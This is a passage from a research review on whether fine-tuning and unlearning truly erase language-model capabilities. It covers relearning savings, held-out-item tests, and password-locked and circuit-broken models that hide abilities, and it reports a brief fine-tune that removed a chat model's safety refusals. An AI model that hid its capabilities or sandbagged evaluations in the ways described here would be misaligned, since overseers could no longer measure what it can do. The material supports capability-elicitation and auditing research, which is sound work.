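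Savings also depend on how many times a model has forgotten and relearned a task. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) trained image networks on ten tasks repeatedly, and the effort needed to relearn a task fell roughly as a power law in the number of repetitions. A single round of forgetting and relearning may therefore be weak evidence about a model that has been through several.

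### Recovery of items left out of retraining

Retraining is a weak test of whether a model kept a capability, because it can teach the capability again. One solution is to retrain on some of the old items and test the others. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught a small network 100 random pairs of inputs and outputs, then trained it on five new pairs until it got many of the old ones wrong. When they retrained it on some of the old pairs, the others at first improved almost as much, even when they retrained it on only ten of the 100. The pairs were random, so practising one could not teach the network another.

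A version of their argument for a network with a single linear output shows why this happens. Suppose the network had learned the right outputs for two inputs, a and b, and later training then added a random change g to its weights. The errors are now a · g and b · g. A small training step on a alone changes the weights by −ε(a · g)a, where ε is the step size. If the entries of g are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², this step lowers half the squared error on b by an average of

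ε σ² (a · b)²

This is never negative, and it is zero only if the two inputs are at right angles. The same damage g caused both errors, so undoing the part of g that affects a also tends to reduce the error on b.

*Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) turned this into a standard protocol. The protocol splits the old items into two sets, lets the network partly forget both, retrains it on one set and measures how much its error on the other falls.

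However, a gain on untrained items doesn't prove that retraining on the *old* task caused it. *Unicycling Helps Your French* (Harvey and Stone, 1995) repeated Hinton and Plaut's experiment, but after the forgetting, it trained the network on five more new pairs unrelated to any earlier ones. After one pass, performance on the original 100 pairs had improved in 63% of 380 runs, but after the fifth pass fewer than half the runs still showed an improvement.

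Their explanation is geometric. Forgetting moves the weights away from the point where the network had learned the old pairs. In a high-dimensional space, a straight path from the new weights toward almost any unrelated target at first moves closer to that earlier point. Training on almost anything can therefore produce a small, brief gain on untrained items. Such a gain is still a sign that the network kept something, but a large gain that unrelated training does not produce is much better evidence that the retraining data mattered.

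### Wrappers around known abilities

Relearning is easier to interpret when we know exactly what the original model could do. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used two kinds of model whose original abilities they knew. Some were transformers whose weights they had compiled directly from a short program, such as one that counts the letter a in a string. Others were small transformers of about 3 million parameters that had learned to count letters and do similar tasks on strings from an artificial grammar.

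They then fine-tuned the models to count b instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model can get all of these strings right by counting a and adding one. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If a model also applies the wrapper to questions about a, it will answer eight for a string with seven a's and look as if it had forgotten how to count them.

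If fine-tuning only added a wrapper, removing it should bring the old ability back. The researchers scored each neuron by multiplying its weights by the gradient of the loss on counting the letter a, then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero. After gentle fine-tuning, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old accuracy, while accuracy on the new task fell. They needed correct counts to choose the neurons, but removing so few neurons can't create a counting procedure, so the ability must have been there already.

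They also retrained the fine-tuned models to count a. For comparison, they took models that had learned to count b but never a, and trained those on the same task. The comparison models needed 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy. How fast the fine-tuned models relearned depended on how often the original training had included b:

- When b made up 30% of the counting questions, the model already knew how to count it, and fine-tuning mostly strengthened that ability. Relearning a took between 100 and 1,000 steps, so savings were between 78% and 98%.
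- When b made up only 0.1%, the model relied on the shortcut, and relearning a took about 3,000 steps. Savings were about 33%.

The lower figure is surprising, because rare exposure to b was also the condition in which deleting a few neurons was enough to restore the ability. The ability was intact behind a wrapper that gradient steps were slow to remove, although saving a third of the steps would suggest that most of it was gone. The learning rate may partly explain the low figure, because Jain and colleagues deliberately retrained at a lower rate than they had used for fine-tuning, while the comparison models reached perfect accuracy only at a higher rate. The step counts therefore probably understate how much of the ability survived.

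Training models to give wrong answers did not remove the ability either. In another version, the researchers fine-tuned models to report the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. These models relearned about as quickly as the others.

A high enough learning rate did change the result. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a compiled model at a learning rate of 0.01, they could revive its counting by retraining at 0.0001. After fine-tuning at 0.1, retraining at a low rate no longer revived it. Their conclusion that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying abilities applies to fine-tuning at a learning rate ten to a thousand times below that of the original training. Compiled models are also unusually sparse, which may make their abilities easier to switch on and off than those of a trained network.

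### Stories with a twist

Jain and colleagues tried a more realistic case with language models of 91 million parameters, trained on short children's stories. Each story came with labels such as "twist" or "bad ending", and the models learned to write stories to match. They then fine-tuned the models in three ways to stop them from writing twists. All three methods removed every story with a twist from the data. The second also replaced an unrelated label with "twist", and the third also added the "twist" label to stories without twists.

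Afterwards, they retrained each model on stories with twists. The control's original training data contained no twists. The table gives the percentage of generated stories that contained one, according to a classifier that was right 92% of the time. All three fine-tuned models had been trained at the higher of two learning rates.

| | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
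| Twists removed | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Twists removed, labels swapped | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Twists removed, false labels added | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Never trained on twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Leaving twists out of the data suppressed them only halfway. False labels brought the model down to the control's level, so they give the fairest comparison. That model reached 56% within 30 steps of retraining, while the control was still at 44% after 300.

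The savings depend on the threshold chosen. At a threshold of 44%, they are at least 90%. At 80%, they disappear, because the control had reached that level by 3,000 steps and the model with false labels had not. The measured percentages are noisy, however, as the drop from 88 to 50 in the second row shows, and the fine-tuned models predicted the text of twist stories better than the control throughout. Reporting the whole relearning curve avoids the need to choose a single threshold.

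### Old biographies that return together

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* makes the clearest use of untrained items in a language model. It trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and workplace. It then fine-tuned the model to answer questions about people from these biographies, and after that on questions about 20,000 new people.

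Within 150 steps of the last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To see how much the model had retained, the researchers took copies of it from different points in training, retrained each for one pass on half the old questions and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100% accuracy, and a copy from the end of the stage, thousands of steps later, recovered to 96%.

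One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the retraining could not have taught the model the missing answers. This holds for a retraining set of any size, and the one used here was large. The result is also different from the brief effect that Harvey and Stone found. The model had been training on questions about the new people all along, in the same format, and that had raised accuracy on questions about the earlier people only to about 20%.

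The collapse probably happened because the new people had no biographies. The earlier questions had taught the model to look up facts it had already stored, while the later ones made it store facts from the questions themselves. The model can't simply have forgotten how to answer questions, because the format was the same. Palit and colleagues later traced a similar collapse to a shift common to all the old facts, which would also explain why retraining the model on some of them restores the rest.

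*Spurious Forgetting* opens with an example that shows a larger effect but is harder to interpret. Training a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples instructing it to be absolutely obedient, repeated ten times, cut its safety score on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals, also repeated ten times, brought the score back to about 99%. But ten refusals may be enough to teach almost any chat model to refuse, and a test made up of harmful requests can't distinguish a model with good judgement from one that refuses everything. To see how much of the recovery came from the original safety training, one would need to train a model without safety training on the same ten refusals.

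### Updates at right angles

The paper also offers a theory of why the knowledge survives. Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by a matrix W, and fine-tuning adds a change ΔW that is at right angles to W, meaning that WᵀΔW = 0. The output moves from WX to (W + ΔW)X. But if a later layer multiplies this by Wᵀ, it gets

Wᵀ(W + ΔW)X = WᵀWX

which is exactly what it would have got before fine-tuning. The change has added something new to the signal without disturbing the old part, so a suitable readout can still recover it.

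In a stack of such layers, each with a residual connection that adds its input to its output, the shifts accumulate. If no weight matrix is larger than δ and no change larger than ε, the final output moves by at most

L ε (1 + δ)^(L−1) ‖X₀‖

where L is the number of layers and ‖X₀‖ is the size of the original input. Small changes in many layers can therefore add up to a large shift at the output, even if each layer keeps its old signal.

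The derivation assumes linear layers, small weights and exact right angles, none of which holds in a full transformer. When the researchers measured the angles, the updates from the first 150 steps lay in nearly the same space as those that had taught the old questions, as one would expect if they were undoing that training. Only the later updates were close to right angles to those earlier ones, mainly in the bottom layers. The theory may therefore explain why so little knowledge was lost over the thousands of steps that followed, but not why accuracy initially fell from 100% to 10%.

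Still, the bound suggests that freezing the bottom layers would help, because fewer layers would then contribute to the shift. With the input embeddings and seven layers frozen, accuracy on the old questions after learning the new ones rose from 11% to 44%. Of the other methods tested that used no real old data, none that learned the new questions equally well got above 23%. Replaying a fifth of the old data gave 77%. Retraining could recover 96%, so freezing kept less than half of the hidden knowledge accessible.

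The best number of layers to freeze depends on the new task. In the obedience experiment, freezing six layers cut the share of harmful requests that the model obeyed from 99.8% to 1.2%, while freezing three left it at 79.6%. When the model learned a series of edited facts, freezing one layer after the first batch raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, but freezing six lowered it to 51%.

*Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) extended this work to Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. According to Wang, retraining on 50 to 100 examples for one to three passes is often enough to reverse such forgetting, because fine-tuning mostly disrupts the first three to five tokens of an answer, which then throws off the rest. Freezing layers in a 3-billion-parameter model barely changed how long it stayed aligned with its task,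 from 2.8 tokens to 2.9 on Wang's measure. If this account is right, supplying the first few words of an answer should often restore the rest without any retraining.

Wang places the damage in the output layer, but *Spurious Forgetting* places it mainly in the bottom layers. Wang's test for true forgetting is doubtful because it counts knowledge as lost whenever the hidden states have moved more than a fixed distance, and features can drift without knowledge being lost.

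### A specific trace or good general features

A fine-tuned model may relearn French quickly because its general features make any language easy to learn, rather than because its French survived. Luo and colleagues therefore used a model trained only on English as their control, and Jain and colleagues used models that could already count another letter.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, took this control down to single facts. The facts were invented, for instance that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium, and each went through three different histories in copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B:

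- In the learned history, the model trained on the fact itself.
- In the control history, it saw Myrorak and zoridium equally often but never together.
- In the wrong-answer history, it learned that Myrorak's element was something else.

All copies then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, without replay. After 100 steps, Zhou retrained separate copies on each of 192 facts, using two sentences that stated the fact, and followed the log-odds of the right answer:

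log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of the right answer among eight possible answers. Over the first 16 steps, the log-odds rose by an average of 0.18 more in the learned history than in the control, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 54%. The wrong-answer history gave no advantage over the control. Practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element therefore didn't explain the result, although learning the wrong answer may have cancelled some of the benefit of that practice.

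The model needed about four updates to raise p to 90% for a fact it had never seen in any form. When it had learned the fact before, it needed about 0.7 fewer updates than the control, a saving of 18% relative to first learning. The model had therefore kept a small trace of the particular fact.

Zhou's experiment measures something different from the biography experiment, so its result is compatible with the 96% recovery there. Zhou's control went through the same stream of new facts and the same retraining, so any benefit from getting used to the task again should appear in both histories and cancel out, leaving only the part specific to the fact. The invented facts were also trained for only 500 to 750 steps, compared with 80,000 for the biographies.

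Zhou's facts were also only partly forgotten. At test time, the right answer's log-odds were still about 0.4 higher in the learned history than in the control. The savings remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference, but the adjustment had to extrapolate for some facts. Harsher training nearly closed the gap, but only by ruining the model's predictions in general. Even two models with the same history but different random seeds gave noticeably different answers, so no control can match a fine-tuned model perfectly.

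### Telling revival from new learning

The most direct safeguard is to run the same retraining on a control model that never had the ability, because this shows how much the examples teach by themselves. No fixed number of examples is small enough to replace this control for every ability, since ten examples can't teach a model French but might teach it to refuse requests.

Freezing the lower layers during retraining also limits new learning, because the model can use only the features those layers still produce. Ramasesh and colleagues recovered much of the performance on an old image task by retraining just the top of the network. This method still needs a control, because general features may be enough to learn the task. It can also fail to recover a capability if fine-tuning changed the lower layers, even when that change would be easy to undo.

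Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between models that had once known German and models that had only learned French, gave both time to adjust, and then trained them on German. Swapping the lowest four of the twelve encoder layers caused the largest drop in the advantage of having known German. The faster relearning therefore came mainly from how those layers processed sound, below the level of individual speech sounds. A model can relearn a language faster because it kept some of this sound processing, even after losing most of the words.

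Training a matched control for a large language model is usually too expensive, and the best substitute is often to test the retrained model on items left out of the retraining set. This works well for unrelated facts such as birthdays. It works less well for skills, because practising some sums also teaches a model to do others. When a few examples bring back a skill, the evidence that it was revived rather than relearned is how few examples there were and how quickly the skill returned. Sheikh's mathematics model needed only five updates to recover almost all of what it had lost. This is strong evidence of revival, because a model can hardly learn competition mathematics in five updates.

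## Models trained on purpose to hide or lose a capability

When ordinary fine-tuning makes an ability disappear, a failed attempt to recover it is hard to interpret, because nobody knows beforehand whether the network still contains it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to hide an ability that they can switch back on. They then know the ability is still there, so any recovery method that misses it has failed. They can also try the method on a model that never learned the ability. If the method seems to recover the ability there, it must have taught it.

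### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. For the programming experiments, they took good answers from a 7-billion-parameter model and poor ones from a 1-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the larger one. They then fine-tuned the larger model to give good answers when the prompt contained the password and poor ones when it didn't. Most of the prompts paired with poor answers contained a wrong password, so that only the right one would work.

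Without the password, the locked model performs about as well as the small one. The password reveals its real performance, and that score is the target for any recovery method.

The researchers then tried to restore the hidden performance without the password. On three tasks that required long answers (programming, competition mathematics and explaining mistakes in code), fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize. The number of examples needed therefore depends partly on the task's format, and needing hundreds doesn't show that an ability was nearly erased.

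Recovery also spread to subjects that the demonstrations did not cover. With 512 demonstrations from a single area of mathematics, or a single level of difficulty, the model recovered as much on the other areas or levels as it did with demonstrations from all of them. Recovery also carried over between programming and mathematics in a model locked on both. On MMLU, recovery varied more by subject.

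In another version, each area had its own password, and unlocking one area still usually unlocked the others. These locks worked less well, however, since the models did somewhat better without the password and somewhat worse with it, especially when the areas were hard to tell apart.

The lock spread in the same way. When the researchers left one area out of the lock training, the model still gave poor answers there. The training therefore seems to have taught the model to answer badly in general, and a few good answers in any area were enough to undo this.

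### Poor demonstrations and reinforcement learning

Recovery was incomplete when the demonstrations were poor. Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from Llama 7B, an older model that often got the tasks wrong. The locked models then outperformed Llama 7B but often remained well below their own performance with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. This matters for testing very capable models because people may be unable to write demonstrations at the level of the hidden ability.

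Even correct demonstrations didn't always fully restore a capability. When the task was explaining mistakes in code, a model fine-tuned on reference explanations still performed well below its level with the password. Fine-tuning on explanations written by the strong model closed nearly all of the gap. The reference explanations were probably too unlike the model's own for it to imitate them well.

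Small gains need careful interpretation. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning the locked model on the weak model's answers slightly raised its score, even though those were the answers it had been trained to give when it was locked. Harvey and Stone saw a similar effect in their small network, where almost any further training briefly improved performance on old items.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to recognize good answers. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers per round and was then trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes when the locked model's initial visible answers were good enough. The 1-billion-parameter model was so weak at mathematics that the locked model imitating it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

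Reinforcement learning can reward a hidden ability only when the model produces some correct answers. If one answer in ten is right, a round of 640 gives about 64 correct answers to train on, but if only one in 10,000 is right, most rounds give none. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model so that it produced random tokens, reinforcement learning could not unlock it at all. Briefly fine-tuning the model on mediocre demonstrations first often helped, because it gave the model some correct answers to build on.

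### Comparing ways to unlock a model

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on two kinds of locked model. Some had an ordinary password lock. Others were also trained with circuit-breaking, which diverted their internal activations from their usual course when the password was missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities but steering failed, and on programming only fine-tuning worked.

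Le and colleagues dispute the result for steering. Instead of adding a fixed vector to the activations, they replaced one coordinate with the value it has when the model is unlocked:

h′ = h − (h · v) v + t v

Here h is the activation, v is the unit vector from the average locked state to the average unlocked state, and t is the unlocked state's coordinate along v. The edit is the same for every question, so it can't supply any answers.

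In one small model, the coordinate was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the coordinate about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Adding 40 to the locked value would have brought it only to 12, with almost no effect on accuracy, so someone who tried only that would have missed the hidden ability.

Across eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%, and adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3%. On Hofstätter and colleagues' password-locked models, the edit recovered 94% and 99% in two versions of Mistral 7B but only 44% in Gemma 2 9B.

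The edit requires some examples of the model behaving normally, which in this case came from unlocking it with the password. Two to five pairs of locked and unlocked activations were enough. A version that did not use the password recovered only about 28% of the gap.

The right direction also depends on how the ability was hidden. A direction measured on school science questions worked on other subjects, as long as the same kind of lock covered both. But the direction for models prompted to answer wrongly recovered almost nothing in models with a trained lock, whose own direction was almost at right angles to it.

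Fine-tuning did much worse in a later test. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on four of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, all versions of Mistral. The table shows percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give about 25%.

| | Start of answer supplied | Five examples in prompt | Small adapter fine-tuned | All weights fine-tuned |
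|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password lock, base model | 57.0 | 57.8 | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| Password lock, chat model | 50.3 | 51.4 | 21.5 | 17.8 |
| Circuit-breaking added, base model | 60.8 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
| Circuit-breaking added, chat model | 25.4 | 28.1 | 34.0 | 29.4 |

On the plain locks, five examples in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning, probably because the fine-tuning used only a few demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds on multiple-choice questions. With circuit-breaking added to the base model, fine-tuning worked better, and the five examples left accuracy close to guessing. A researcher who used only one of the methods would have wrongly concluded that one of these models lacked the ability.

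Niyigaba and colleagues also tried a more targeted approach. They trained a small correction to only those attention heads whose activity became less coordinated with that of related heads when the model held back. With the same number of demonstrations as ordinary fine-tuning, this method reached about 52% on both plain locks. The demonstrations were therefore sufficient, and ordinary fine-tuning had used them poorly.

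Results were equally mixed for four newer models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, that were prompted to answer wrongly. Their weights had not changed, so they could still answer correctly. Adding five examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 27.3% to 73.0%, but lowered a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's score from 24.3% to 15.6%. Fine-tuning raised the Mistral model's score to 68.1%.

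### A hidden ability that looks erased

Circuit-breaking produced the clearest case of a hidden ability that tests can miss. Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken models, whose accuracy was still within 4 points of the original ceiling when they were given the password. Removing the small adapter that did the circuit-breaking also restored the plain lock. But the usual tests would suggest that the ability was gone, because Le and colleagues' edit recovered none of the lost accuracy and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of it. They explain that the diversion happens again every time the model processes an input, so later layers undo any fixed change made in earlier ones.

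Tests can also overstate recovery, because a multiple-choice score can rise a long way without restoring a usable ability. On one of Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit-broken models, the edit appeared to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers compared only the scores of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers. Models with plain password locks showed no such difference.

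### Unlearning and unrelated facts

Unlearning, by contrast, aims to erase chosen knowledge, so it fails if any of that knowledge comes back. It is hard to show that the model recovered the knowledge rather than learning it again from the test.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a strict definition. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether an event happened in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the model's weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. Unlearning has erased the fact if

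I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information. In other words, the final weights would give no clue to which year was right.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large network, so the researchers estimate it with held-out facts. They apply unlearning to a set of facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. Like the birthdays in the biography experiment, these facts don't reveal one another, so retraining on hundreds of them can't teach the model the held-out answers.

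They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One raises the model's loss on the unwanted facts while training it to keep the rest, one trains it on wrong answers, and one, called RMU, scrambles its activations on the unwanted material. The removed facts included dates of historical events, exam questions and questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. They measured success with

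recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning did not help much. In one test, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that the model's performance on other material collapsed, but retraining still brought back much of the removed knowledge.

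This ratio makes recovery look somewhat more complete than it was, because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one scores 52.8%, the recovery rate is 88%. But guessing among four options gives 25%, so the unlearned model has 27.8 of the original's 35 points above chance, or 79%. Most of the knowledge was still there, but perhaps a fifth was not recovered.

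Deeb and Roger got different results for facts taught by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model on invented people's birth years and then tried to remove those facts. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. As a control, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birth years, and it scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones. If the original model knew nearly all the answers, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what a model that never learned them would get.

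Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a shallow way that is easy to reverse. They tested only one such set of facts, but many of the experiments in this report also taught a model something in a short training run and then measured how much it forgot. Those experiments may overstate how easily a model loses what it learned over a long pretraining.

The held-out test assumes that the facts are hidden together. To check this assumption, Deeb and Roger taught the model birth years by training only the lower half of its layers, then trained only the upper half to suppress some people's years and keep others'. The lower half therefore still held the knowledge, and the upper half had to learn person by person which years to suppress. Accuracy on the suppressed years fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

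The test could still miss facts that are each hidden in a different part of the network. Like other tests on held-out items, it also doesn't suit skills such as programming.

### Controls that never learned

For small image classifiers, researchers can run the ideal control, which is to retrain the network from scratch without the unwanted data. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) did this with CIFAR-10 in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They tried to make a network forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. They chose unusual ones because a network recognizes an ordinary airplane whether or not it trained on that particular picture.

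After unlearning, accuracy on the 500 pictures was about 50%. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on only the other training images. With several unlearning methods, accuracy on the 500 pictures rose to nearly 100%. The network trained from scratch without those pictures stayed just below 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the other images could not have taught the network to recognize them. These unlearning methods had therefore left information about the 500 pictures in the network, and ordinary further training made it usable again.

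Networks whose weights had stayed close to their original values were the most vulnerable. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried adding noise to the weights or deliberately pushing them away from those values. Both methods made the removal much more lasting but reduced accuracy on new test images. This fits Luo and colleagues' result with an artificial grammar, where an ability decayed inside the model as its weights drifted. For language models, however, *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that how far the weights move can be a misleading measure. A large change may mostly affect weights that other knowledge depends on, while a small change may be enough if it affects the weights that matter for the removed knowledge.

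Unrelated training can bring back removed knowledge in language models too. A 2026 comparison fine-tuned six versions of Llama 3 8B, each unlearned with a different method, on school mathematics. Their scores on the multiple-choice biology questions that unlearning had targeted rose by 5 to 41 points. One version also gained 30 points in general knowledge, so it had probably recovered from general damage. The other five showed no comparable general gain, but two of them wrote incoherent text, which makes their higher biology scores hard to interpret.

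In the same comparison, the researcher also tried to recover the knowledge by editing activations. In the two versions where the researcher read the explanations closely, only 40% and 47% of the newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them. The unlearning itself caused some of this mismatch, since even answers that had been right all along often came with contradictory reasoning. As with circuit-breaking, multiple-choice scores alone overstated the recovery.

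A control matters just as much when the test changes only the head. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) made image classifiers unlearn one class at a time, then froze the backbone and retrained the head on random feature vectors instead of images. They kept the head's own label for vectors it confidently assigned to one of the remaining classes, and gave the removed class's label to the vectors it was least confident about.

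They compared this with an earlier method by Ha and colleagues, which rebuilds the class's head weights from five real pictures. The table shows average accuracy in percent on the removed class for four of the ten unlearning methods and for a network trained without the class. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and the researchers tested ten of them.

| | CIFAR-10, random features | CIFAR-10, five pictures | TinyImageNet, random features | TinyImageNet, five pictures |
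|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the class | 32.7 | 10.5 | 39.4 | 4.2 |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2 | 70.9 | 44.2 | 86.2 |
| DELETE | 95.2 | 75.9 | 33.8 | 48.4 |
| SCRUB | 33.2 | 1.4 | 35.8 | 59.2 |
| Negative Gradient+ | 23.1 | 1.8 | 30.6 | 37.0 |

In the first row, a network that had never seen the class reached 33% on CIFAR-10 after its head was adjusted without any images. Without this control, SCRUB's 33.2% would look like partial recovery of a hidden class. Bad Teacher and DELETE score far above the control, so these methods had mostly disconnected the class from the output and left its features in place.

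On TinyImageNet, the two tests give different results. With random features, three of the four methods score below the control and Bad Teacher scores only slightly above it, which alone would suggest that the class was gone. With five real pictures, all four score far above the control's 4.2%. The models' features had therefore kept some information about the class that the test with random features didn't detect, so a score no better than the control's on one test is not enough to show that the class was erased.

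The outcome can also depend on the dataset. *UNO* (2025) took image generators that had unlearned one kind of image and briefly retrained each on 20 examples. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, every unlearned model then produced more of the removed images than a control trained without them. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced fewer than the control. Each figure comes from a single run, but the contrast is a reason to test unlearning methods on more than one dataset.

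*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) restricts unlearning to the parts of a language model that contribute most to an unwanted ability. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the average score on questions about hazardous subjects from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's general performance. It also slowed recovery of the ability, although strong enough retraining partly restored it. Some of that recovery may have been new learning, but we can't tell how much without retraining a model that never had the ability for comparison.

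O'Brien and colleagues made such a control for language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering the unwanted material out of the pretraining data. Some of the knowledge may still reappear even when none of that material remains, because, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out, language models can infer things that their training data never stated.

### From planted cases to ordinary fine-tuning

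Password-locking favours recovery because half of the training consists of good answers to prompts with the password. Like replay, these examples maintain the ability while the model learns to hide it. Narrow fine-tuning has no such examples to protect the abilities it leaves out. The high recovery rates on locked models therefore show that the recovery methods can work, but not how often ordinary fine-tuning leaves an ability intact.

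The locks may also be unusually easy to undo because fine-tuning put them there. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small transformers that applied a series of simple functions to numbers. Some learned the functions first and the lock afterwards, while others learned both together. Those that learned both together needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though still only a small number. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back because of goals they have developed or because of reasoning within a prompt.

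In other respects, a deliberately trained lock may be harder to bypass than one that arises as a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their MMLU lock on prompts that already contained a correct example, so that the model would learn to answer badly even after seeing one. Circuit-breaking goes further and makes the model resist changes to its activations. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't designed to produce either kind of resistance, so a prompt that fails on a locked model might still recover a capability in a model that was only fine-tuned on a different task.

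Deliberate locking and ordinary fine-tuning may also hide abilities in different ways. Le and colleagues found that a single coordinate controlled the password locks, with a sharp threshold. Palit and colleagues restored many old facts by removing one direction from each weight matrix, so a shared shift can hide abilities after ordinary fine-tuning too. But the directions in Le and colleagues' models changed with the method of hiding, and a direction found in a locked model may be useless for recovering an ability lost by accident.

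The unlearning results seem to apply more directly to narrow fine-tuning. Training aimed at removing pretrained facts left most of them recoverable, so a short fine-tuning run that only leaves them out of the data will probably not erase them either. This argument is weaker for longer runs. Unlearning usually includes training to preserve the model's other abilities, which limits how far the weights can move, while narrow fine-tuning may have no such limit. After 1,000 steps of training on English, Luo and colleagues' bilingual model lost nearly all its advantage in relearning French, although nothing in the data targeted French.

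If a recovery method fails to restore an ability lost after narrow fine-tuning, researchers can test the method on a copy of the original model trained to hide the same ability. If the method fails there too, its failure on the fine-tuned model is little evidence of erasure. If it restores the ability in the copy, erasure becomes more likely, though the fine-tuned model's ability could still be hidden in a different way.
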